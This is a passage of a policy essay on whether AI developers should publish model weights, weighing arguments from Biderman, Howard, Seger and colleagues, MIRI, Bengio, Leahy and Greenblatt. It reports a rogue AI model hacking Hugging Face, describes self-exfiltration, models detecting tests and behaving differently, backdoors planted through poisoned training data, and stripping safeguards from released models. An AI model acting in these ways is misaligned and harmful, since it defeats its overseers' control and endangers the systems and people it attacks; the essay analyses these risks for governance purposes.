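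### Control by users

The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues compared this power to that of social media platforms, and expected it to matter more as people get more of their information through AI. A school, a newspaper or a company in another country can set different rules if it has the weights. Biderman argued that acceptable use depends on circumstances the original developer cannot know in advance.

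An incident in July 2026 gave this argument some practical support. A rogue OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

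Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he had a strong incentive to publicise the story, but it is still a good example of their benefits. Closed providers could approve security teams in advance, but this would help only the teams that had applied. Attackers can also use open-weight models without permission.

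Releasing weights also lets people run models on their own devices. Surman hoped they would do this with their private data, without sending anything to a third party. A local copy also stays available if a supplier or government withdraws access. Zingg and colleagues point out that US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign user with downloaded weights would have kept a working model, though it would have slowly fallen behind newer ones.

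Kapoor and colleagues also argue that varied models make society more resilient. If thousands of applications depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way at the same time. They compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many used similar processors. Users can customise open-weight models more freely, so the resulting applications should differ more.

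The argument that open weights lead to a greater variety of models is plausible, but it is the weakest of the arguments about users, because customised models are often built on the same base model. In Zingg and colleagues' list, the Bulgarian model BgGPT started from Google's Gemma 2, and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION started from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A flaw in Gemma 2 could therefore turn up in both countries' models. Free weights may encourage this, since they spare people the expense of training a model from scratch. Real variety requires several organisations that can afford to train their own.

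### Scientists, civil society and companies

Advocates of openness used the same words for rather different demands. For scientists like Biderman, openness was a norm of research. She wanted training data and evaluation code as well as weights, partly because different papers reported different scores for the same model on the same test. She also wanted public money to address a problem that free weights from Meta would not fix. She told the Senate that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

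Civil-society groups wanted a check on corporate power. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues recalled how Microsoft nearly monopolised web browsers in the late 1990s and how Mozilla's open-source Firefox gave it competition. They hoped that open models would bring similar competition to AI, but wrote that open source "alone will not cure all of AI's problems".

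Surman therefore asked the Senate for a federal privacy law, strong competition rules and binding obligations that would cover open-source developers too. He opposed a restrictive licensing regime, which he thought would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI. He also warned that some companies used openness as a "facade", and suggested that the law should require more of a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy than of a small non-profit.

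In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's strategy in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its commercial rivals, and said that developers wanted to control their own models and protect their data. He also described how Meta would benefit. Apple had restricted what Meta could build for phones, and Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, it lost little by giving them away. On safety, he repeated Meta's argument that outside scrutiny makes models safer and added that large institutions with more computing power could hold off small malicious actors.

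A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He moved back towards openness in August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a personal computer, and said that more would follow. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an accompanying essay in which Zuckerberg warned against leaving control of advanced AI to a select few.

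Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises to distribute superintelligence widely, for example by giving every user a very capable personal agent. Meta could provide these agents without releasing their weights. This would not satisfy Biderman, who wanted to study the models, or Surman, who wanted alternatives to companies like Meta.

The three groups disagreed most openly over whether Llama was open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said that it was not. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of users or any field of use. Llama 2's licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission, and it prohibited purposes such as running critical infrastructure. OSI objected to Meta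 calling Llama 2 open source, not to Meta protecting itself from competitors.

Other advocates disagreed over how much it mattered that Llama 2's licence was not open source. EleutherAI applauded the release but, in the same post, accused Meta of spreading "misinformation" about the licence, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols accused Meta of "open source washing" in The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023). Amanda Brock, the head of the British industry group OpenUK, agreed that the licence did not qualify but still welcomed "a significant release of Open Technology", according to Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*. After the release of Llama 3, OSI complained in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that newer licences were even worse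 because they shut out people in the European Union.

The advocates were far apart on how much control developers should keep. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) thought nobody should restrict what people use a model for, since nobody can foresee every good use, while Meta wanted to keep some restrictions for itself. Their dispute had little to do with catastrophic risk, because a terrorist would ignore a licence whatever it prohibited. Meta's position also shifted with its interests. Llama 2's licence had forbidden people to use the model's outputs to train other large language models, but by 2026 Zuckerberg was defending distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

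### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most ambitious case for release. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was his reply to the July 2023 paper on licensing that Anderljung had helped to lead. If AI stayed weak, he wrote, ordinary liability law would be enough and licensing would be at worst a shame. He asked what licensing would do if AI instead became the most powerful technology in history.

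Howard argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A government that insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself away from almost everyone and let them use only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study it and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Everyone who wants power then has a reason to get the weights, by bribery, blackmail or theft if necessary, and weights are easy to copy. The full technology ends up with the very rich and the unscrupulous but not with the law-abiding public. Howard thought that such groups could become more powerful than any state.

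Howard's alternative was to trust the public, as Enlightenment thinkers had done when they asked what would happen if everyone had an education or a vote. He argued that most people are not malicious and, with full access to AI, could use it to protect one another. He wanted governments to regulate the use of models but not their development, and to secure the dangerous equipment that a criminal would need. He admitted that protecting every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less intrusive than restricting every computer.

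Howard's argument is strong because he accepts the catastrophic-risk groups' main premise and still reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone who wants to keep the most powerful models closed has to say who will watch the people who hold them. But he concludes too quickly that, because some criminals will steal a model, everyone might as well have it. A public release reaches everyone at once, whereas a stolen copy may reach only a few well-organised groups. His faith in the good majority and EleutherAI's comparison with Photoshop are also less convincing when the threat is a new pathogen, and liability law punishes people only after the harm.

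Howard thought there was plenty of time to work this out. He cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent, an estimate that now looks too low.

Surman agreed with Howard about licensing but disagreed with him about regulating only the uses of AI. He imagined a company that adapts a leading laboratory's model into a mental-health chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. Some of the faults may come from the original model, and its developer may be the only one able to correct them. He therefore told the Senate to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate applications alone.

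### The analogy with open-source software

Howard wrote that models are "just software", and much of the case for release relies on the success of open-source software, which most websites run on. Security experts have long taught that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it, and that with enough reviewers somebody will spot each bug. If this holds for models, openness makes them safer and largely removes the main worry about release.

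The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper tested the analogy with questions that Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had proposed for any publication that could help both attackers and defenders. They asked whether attackers would have found the weakness anyway, how many more people would work on a defence, and whether defenders could easily make a fix and get it to everyone. For ordinary software, the answers usually favour publication, because attackers find many flaws on their own, while a patch is easy to make, fixes the flaw completely and spreads quickly through automatic updates. For highly capable AI, the paper tentatively concluded that publication would favour attackers, because developers often do not know what inside a model causes a flaw and their fixes tend to be partial.

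Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich returned to the question in 2026. They considered models whose data and training code are public as well as their weights, the case where the analogy with open-source software is strongest. It still fails in several ways. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and compare the two copies bit by bit. This is impractical for a leading language model, because training is enormously expensive and gives slightly different weights each time. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data. A dishonest developer can also plant a hidden behaviour with only a few poisoned documents in a collection too large for anyone to inspect properly.

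Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, but a developer has to retrain a model from scratch to be certain a flaw is gone. Methods short of full retraining sometimes leave the flaw in place and only make it harder to detect.

The most damaging difference between browser updates and model updates is who gets hurt when someone skips them. People who fail to update their web browser mainly endanger themselves, so they have a reason to install the patch. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has every reason to keep the flawed version, and the victims will be other people. That person's copy stays flawed even if every honest user installs the fix. The Centre's 2023 paper described a milder form of the problem. Safety updates often remove something a model could do before, so even harmless users, such as people making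 nude art, may prefer the old version.

The analogy with open-source software has some merit. The programs that load and run a model are ordinary software, and reviewers have caught malicious code in some of those on Hugging Face. But open-source software's record is weaker than its admirers suggest, since companies that build on it usually fail to install patches. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the newer argument that secrecy protects software less than it used to, because AI can help attackers reconstruct hidden code. This is a good reason to publish the code of programs that people already have on their devices. It applies less well to a closed model, because the company never releases the weights.

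The failure of the analogy weakens the claim that openness makes models safer, but it affects the arguments from research and user control much less, because they do not depend on patching.

Some openness advocates have also tried to solve the problem of repairing released models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that included Biderman, filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that the model would never learn it. Fine-tuning a finished model usually only hides what it knows, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. A model that never had the knowledge is much harder to make dangerous, and Zingg and colleagues count filtering among the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public. But developers have to filter the data before training, so the method cannot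 repair a model that people have already downloaded.

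## The case for withholding the weights of the most capable models

Nobody can reliably repair a model after others have downloaded it, so a developer has to judge the danger before release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that keeping the weights private would be the right decision for some models. They also wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits, added in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky, and thanked Biderman for her comments.

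### Seger and colleagues' argument

Proponents of withholding weights accept that openness has done more good than harm, but argue that some models likely to appear in the near future may pose extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society. They argue that publishing the weights of such a model would help attackers more than defenders, and that other kinds of access can provide much of what people want from openness. They conclude that developers should keep those weights private, "at least initially".

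They meant models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoided the usual term "frontier models" because the frontier moves, and a model that is no longer among the best may still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

Seger and colleagues gave four reasons for expecting attackers to gain more than defenders. First, people who have the weights can remove safeguards and train in dangerous new abilities. Second, they can discover weaknesses that they probably would not have found otherwise. Third, fixes are slow, costly and often incomplete. Fourth, nobody can make people install them.

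Removing safeguards from a model with released weights is easy. Anyone could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Adding a dangerous ability is harder, because it takes suitable data, computing power and some skill. Most people cannot afford to build a leading model, but they could afford to misuse one whose weights were released. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few good answers, such as the location of one critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure.

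From this they drew five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that the weights of some very capable models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".
2. Developers should base the decision on rigorous risk assessments, which must cover what people could do with the model after fine-tuning it.
3. Developers should consider safer alternatives that offer some of the same benefits.
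4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which parts of a model are safe to publish, and when.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

The qualifier in the first recommendation makes this a case for delaying publication. Seger and colleagues thought that a dangerous model might become safe to publish once society had better defences. How much time a delay provides depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In March 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risk of losing control of AI, put the gap between the best closed and open models at roughly two years in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Two years would be useful for preparing defences,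 but a few months would not help much.

### The missing threshold

Openness advocates could reasonably ask which models were too dangerous, and Seger and colleagues had no precise answer. They called it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, but declined to predict how risky that generation would be. These positions are compatible, since people can prepare for a danger without predicting it, but they give a developer little help in deciding whether to release a finished model's weights.

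The obvious substitute was to count the calculations used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. MIRI thought this adequate at the time but expected it to become too high, because better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in March 2024 could be matched by November 2026 with a sixteenth as many, well below the threshold. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower the threshold quickly, and would have preferred to measure a model's ability to do dangerous things.

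A later AI Frontiers essay, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, objects that laws exempting most open models set an arbitrary limit near or behind the frontier. A developer that exceeds the limit faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. Legislators, agencies and courts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the customs they can draw on come mainly from closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control how people use their models.

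This is a good objection to a fixed number. Testing each model would avoid it only if the tests were reliable, and MIRI admitted that they were not, because nobody could establish the true limits of a model's abilities, especially since people might later find new ways of getting more out of it. Yet MIRI also held that a developer should release weights only if it could be confident of causing no significant harm. A developer that accepted both statements could never release a model powerful enough to raise doubts about its safety.

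MIRI justified this strict standard by arguing that developers should not impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton (2024) put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, advising policymakers to keep re-evaluating the risks but calling panic about open release "unwarranted". MIRI agreed with them about the models of the day, which it considered too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it counted the value of outside research as a reason to make those models more open. The two sides disagreed about what a government should do when the evidence about the next model was poor.

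### Structured access and its limits

If developers withhold weights, other people need another way to study and use the models. Besides research interfaces that allow fine-tuning, Seger and colleagues proposed that developers let outside experts attack a model before release, as OpenAI did when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. They also proposed paying members of the public to report dangerous behaviour, although an OpenAI trial that attracted more than 1,500 submissions seemed to turn up few problems that the company's own testers had missed.

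Releasing progressively larger versions through an interface would also produce evidence about whether to publish the weights. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, people are trying to misuse the model, and they would remove those safeguards as soon as they had the weights.

Companies could build products by connecting their software to a closed model, or by downloading the weights after the developer had checked their identity and intentions. Seger and colleagues suggested marking each copy with a unique fingerprint, which might help identify whoever leaked a model. But as the LLaMA leak had shown, this would achieve little once the files were public. Some uses require very few people to have access. For example, a few authorised scientists could use a dangerous drug-discovery system to develop medicines for everyone.

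The main trouble with these arrangements, as Seger and colleagues themselves acknowledged, is that the developer would choose its own critics. It could pick a "friendly" auditor, and if it received more requests for access than it could handle, it would probably favour people it knew or those who served its commercial interests. Academics might do honest work and still have only "independence by permissions", because the developer would decide which parts of the model they could examine. They might not know what access to ask for, and the developer would have little reason to tell them what it suspected about its own product.

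They proposed that, instead of the company, a body with members from several interested groups could decide who gets access and how much, and suggested Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce might do this. Governments could also require audits and make developers respond to the findings. MIRI wanted the US government to fund limited access to the inner workings of powerful models through the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and other tools. These remedies would address much of the complaint, but they need an institution with the power to overrule a company. Without one, researchers who have annoyed a developer are much better off having the weights.

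Seger and colleagues also thought that withholding weights would harm safety research less than people supposed. Many outside researchers lacked the computers to run the largest models, and interpretability methods were not yet practical on models of that size. This was a fair point in 2023, but it weakens as methods improve and more researchers get access to computing power.

Openness advocates also pointed out that keeping weights private does not keep a model safe. Users trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and Howard had warned that determined groups would obtain the weights by theft or blackmail. The catastrophic-risk groups largely agreed. MIRI thought it might be easier for attackers to trick a model than for its owner to stop them, and Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks because even a large model's weights fit in a file that can be copied easily and untraceably.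 But MIRI replied that a developer can protect weights better if it keeps them in only a few places. Bengio thought the leading laboratories lacked a strong security culture and wanted them to improve their physical and digital protection rapidly.

A closed model with poor security is only somewhat safer than an open one, though its developer can still watch for abuse and fix weaknesses.

### Misuse and loss of control

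"Too dangerous to release" can mean that people would use the model to do harm, or that the model would do harm nobody asked for. Withholding the weights protects against these dangers to different degrees.

Misuse is the simpler case. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, MIRI's representative, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a model that can help discover drugs might also help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon. Both uses draw on much the same knowledge, so a developer cannot easily remove one and keep the other. But a developer that withholds the weights can ask who the user is and refuse some requests. A test for misuse is also fairly easy to describe. Skilled evaluators try to get dangerous help from the model by every available method, including fine-tuning, and if they fail, there is some reason to think the model is safe.

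Loss of control does not require a malicious user. MIRI's main example was self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. MIRI thought the models of early 2024 probably could not do this. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent it with strict security, but some of the many people who downloaded a powerful model would be careless or unable to take such precautions.

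This danger is also harder to test for. A model that detects it is being evaluated may then behave differently, and MIRI cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model detecting a test. Even a trustworthy result would apply only to the version tested, because someone could fine-tune a downloaded copy to give it abilities the original lacked.

Withholding weights does much more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. It reduces the number of people who might lose control of a powerful model, but it does not help the developer control it. A large company's own model can also cause trouble, as when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control therefore has a reason to object to training such models, whoever keeps the weights.

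Bengio connected the two dangers in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said there are "crazy people" who might want humanity to disappear, and with a sufficiently powerful model they could create an AI that pursues its own goals against ours. One person's deliberate act would then cause everybody to lose control. If this danger is realistic, the number of people who hold the weights matters a great deal for both risks.

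### Bengio's question about who decides

Bengio made a case for restriction in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He granted that open release might for now do more good than harm to safety, since it helped academics do research and existing systems did not seem powerful enough to be catastrophic. He later said that his own group relied on leading open models. But in the essay he argued that someone would eventually have to decide when the balance had changed, and he asked whether that should be "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments". He thought the answer was obvious for anyone who believed in democracy.

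One of the openness advocates' best arguments also applies to open releases. They objected to a few executives deciding how everyone else could use AI, but when Meta publishes a model, a few executives also decide for everyone else, and nobody can reverse the decision. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found this "terrifying". In *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, he complained that a large company was pushing open models without outside oversight, apparently to raise its profile.

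Bengio's answer is less obvious than he suggested, because people in every country live with the consequences of a release but vote only in their own. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026 forced Anthropic to take both models fully offline. An elected government could enforce the controls because Anthropic still held the weights, but users abroad had no say in the decision. Bengio has long preferred international bodies for this reason. He argued for them again in April 2026, after the announcement of an earlier Mythos model with exceptional hacking abilities, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*.

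Bengio also raised a more basic question, which he called "painful for me," about whether sharing knowledge freely is always good for the world. He had spent his career in a field that shared nearly everything, and had believed that scientific advances should always be positive. He now asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Most people would not. The comparison is a little unfair to general-purpose models, which have many harmless uses, whereas few people outside specialist laboratories need the sequence of a deadly virus. It shows that some knowledge should not be shared freely, but it doesn't establish that the weights of any particular model should be withheld.

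Bengio also disputed the claim that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would defeat the bad ones because most people are good. Howard's trust in the public rests on a similar hope. Bengio argued that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, since nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their owners intend. He also doubted that a majority would win, because an attacker can choose the weapon. Someone could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders are still looking for a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided biological weapons because they could not be sure of protecting their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

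This reply shows that a well-meaning majority is not enough, but it does not show that the attackers would win. Bengio claimed only that nobody could be sure they would lose. In his 2023 FAQ, he had agreed that a large and varied set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one of comparable intelligence, and he wanted to restrict only superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe. He worried most that a new algorithm might suddenly put one system so far ahead of the others that the number of good AIs would not help much. He compared the people in charge of such a system to people holding dynamite, and wanted a committee rather than one person to decide what to ask of it.

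### What the different groups asked for

The catastrophic-risk groups shared a fear of AI catastrophe but had no common policy programme. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, was best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Bengio and Hinton signed the statement, but it contains no demand about weights, so a signatory could still support Meta's releases. The Center's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety duties of developers.

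The Future of Life Institute first called for a six-month pause, then moved towards conditions on release. In April 2023 it asked for independent audits, regulation of access to computing power, liability for harm, and measures to prevent and track leaks. At the end of May, in a comment on the one-sentence statement, it complained that there had been "no hint of a pause" (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

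By June 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had three specific requests about open models. It wanted developers of advanced open-weight models to test them thoroughly in secure environments. It wanted the law to require developers to take "all reasonable measures" to stop people from retraining a model for illegal purposes, and to hold them responsible for the harm if they did not. It also wanted public alternatives, such as the National AI Research Resource, to counter the concentration of power.

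The effect of the second request depends on how a court would interpret "reasonable". If it expected only the best available protection, many developers could comply and still publish. But enough fine-tuning can defeat any known safeguard, so if the court expected protection that worked, nobody could safely publish a capable model, and the rule would amount to a ban.

Some groups asked for a ban on certain releases. In its recommendations for South Korea, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed prohibiting the open-sourcing of "high-risk" systems. A system would count as high-risk if the computing power used to train it exceeded a threshold, which governments would lower as technology improved. The ban would not affect other types of AI.

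The campaign group PauseAI went much further. In October 2024 it proposed a treaty that would bar anyone from training a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). An international agency would approve new training runs and the deployment of models. PauseAI made no separate demand about weights and did not need one, since the treaty would prevent the most dangerous models from being built. It accepted that there might never be a way to make such systems safe, and in that case it wanted the halt to be permanent.

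The conditional restrictions that Seger and colleagues recommend would let a company like OpenAI train a very powerful model, keep the weights and sell access. The general halt in PauseAI's treaty would stop it from training the model at all. The complaint that safety rules protect large closed companies is therefore a serious objection to the restrictions but a poor one to the halt.

PauseAI's proposals would still have been a greater threat to small developers. It suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size and gave one billion parameters as an example, a seventh the size of the smallest LLaMA model. In the longer term, it wanted governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, because these might one day let people build superintelligence on home computers. Open-science advocates could perhaps have accepted a few private models,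 but hardly limits on publishing training methods.

By 2026 the leading advocates of conditional restriction included Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from it. In July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Five days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that closed laboratories stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors.

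Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign would take years even in the best case. But he thought testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

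The same test would still restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can add monitoring and refuse suspicious customers. Amodei acknowledged that this is very difficult with open weights, so the developer of an open model with the same ability might have no acceptable way to release it. He also said that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.

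## Positions between the two sides

Some people who feared an AI catastrophe did not want to restrict open weights, and some who had published weights kept their later work private. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the idea of two clashing camps an oversimplification, partly because people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening future ones.

These in-between positions are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a company has trained a model that makes skilled programmers much faster, including those who break into other people's computers, but gives an amateur biologist no real help in making a weapon. Should it publish the weights? Open models already have much of this programming ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, about as good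 at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Leahy after EleutherAI

Connor Leahy appears to have changed sides. He co-founded EleutherAI to give away language models, then founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that does not publish its models by default. He ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

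Leahy says his beliefs about open source did not change deeply when he founded Conjecture. In a 2022 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he said EleutherAI had never held that everything should be public. He said some loosely connected groups did hold that view, and he strongly disagreed with them. He also rejected the idea that scientists have no responsibility for what others do with their work. He compared the language models of the time to electricity, which he was glad nobody had banned. He said nuclear weapons also use electricity but are "a whole different class of thing". He expected somebody to build a truly dangerous AI system eventually, and hoped its makers would feel able to keep it private.

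He is mostly right that he has been consistent. EleutherAI had made an exception for a vastly larger model in 2021, before Conjecture existed, so he did not invent the reservation afterwards. By his account, EleutherAI also withheld at least two discoveries that could have made models more capable. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model does better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning. EleutherAI later published it.

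Conjecture's researchers keep their work private by default until somebody makes a case for publishing it, a rule Leahy likened to wearing a seat belt. He feared that people trying to make a model safer or easier to understand might discover a trick that made models several times more efficient. He also wanted staff to be able to ask for secrecy without losing standing among their colleagues. Two organisations that both judge each release on its merits can still publish very different amounts if one of them keeps work private by default. Conjecture was also a for-profit company, with ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, although Leahy gave safety as the reason.

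His later campaigning is a bigger departure because it concerns what people build as well as what they publish, but it rests partly on an old belief. In 2022 he already expected human-level AI quite soon, and expected it to resemble existing language models. That was his reason then for giving researchers models to study. It is also a good reason to try to stop the race if the researchers won't finish in time.

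By the reasoning Leahy gave in 2022, releasing the programming model would probably be acceptable if richer organisations already had an equivalent, because they would learn nothing from it. He would have withheld the first model of its kind. The aims of his later campaign raise the prior question of whether the company should train more powerful successors at all.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is also most afraid of losing control of AI. But in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) advises people who share this fear not to campaign against open models, even ones that could help amateurs make biological weapons.

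Greenblatt wrote after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He estimated that making a model with that ability free to download would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, with no deaths in most years and millions in a very few.

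Greenblatt's main inputs were the death toll of COVID-19, which he put at about 30 million, and the added yearly chance of a comparable pandemic, which he put at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. Multiplying these gives somewhat more than 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID. Greenblatt allowed for worse pandemics. He thought a few enormous disasters would account for much of the expected harm, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. He called the estimate quite uncertain, and it could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three.

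The figure also assumes that closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Greenblatt noted that several closed models then on sale lacked them, and gave perhaps a 35 per cent chance that one of these, OpenAI's o3, could already provide this level of help. If it could, an open release would have added fewer deaths than he estimated.

He then asked whether the ordinary benefits of open weights could justify the deaths. Valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, economic output would have to be roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent higher with open weights than if the developer kept the same model's weights private. He doubted that it would be, so on these grounds alone he thought release would do more harm than good.

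Greenblatt changed his mind because of the risk of AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30 per cent. Open models let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model however they like, work with a version that does not refuse requests, and examine its inner workings. They also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these effects would probably reduce the danger from later, far more powerful systems by enough to outweigh the deaths.

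He did not calculate the size of this benefit, but his other estimates imply that even a small one could offset the deaths caused by open release. He expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion of the people now alive. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would have to reduce those expected deaths by one part in 16,000 to prevent as many as it caused. If it caused a million, the necessary reduction would be one part in 1,600.

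If open weights instead raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, they would double the harm rather than cancel it. The estimate of 100,000 deaths therefore matters less than whether open models reduce that risk at all, and Greenblatt had only his judgement to support his view that they do. He admitted that they might increase it, for example by helping more people make AI more capable.

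Several other changes would reverse his conclusion. He said the benefits of release would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. Seger and colleagues had proposed such access in 2023, and providing it would remove much of his reason for tolerating release. He would also oppose release if he expected governments and companies to handle later dangers competently.

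A much lower estimate of takeover risk would also reverse Greenblatt's conclusion. Some openness advocates agree with LeCun that takeover is a fantasy, so they cannot count a lower risk of it as a benefit. If they accept Greenblatt's other figures, the deaths outweigh the economic gains, and the weights should stay private.

Better defences would make release easier to justify. Greenblatt thought DNA synthesis companies could eliminate most of the danger from models at this level of ability by screening orders and checking who their customers are. Removing virology from the training data might cut the danger by a factor of two or three. He considered it unacceptable for a developer to skip such measures or test its models poorly.

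He did not endorse release either. He thought it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and that a company that did it on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He would have preferred a neutral and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, to decide. Open models are popular, and he thought campaigners who opposed them would use up political influence on a cause that was probably mistaken. He wanted campaigners instead to hold companies to their published safety policies and expose poor testing. If a company released such a model after promising not to, he wanted them to attack the broken promise.

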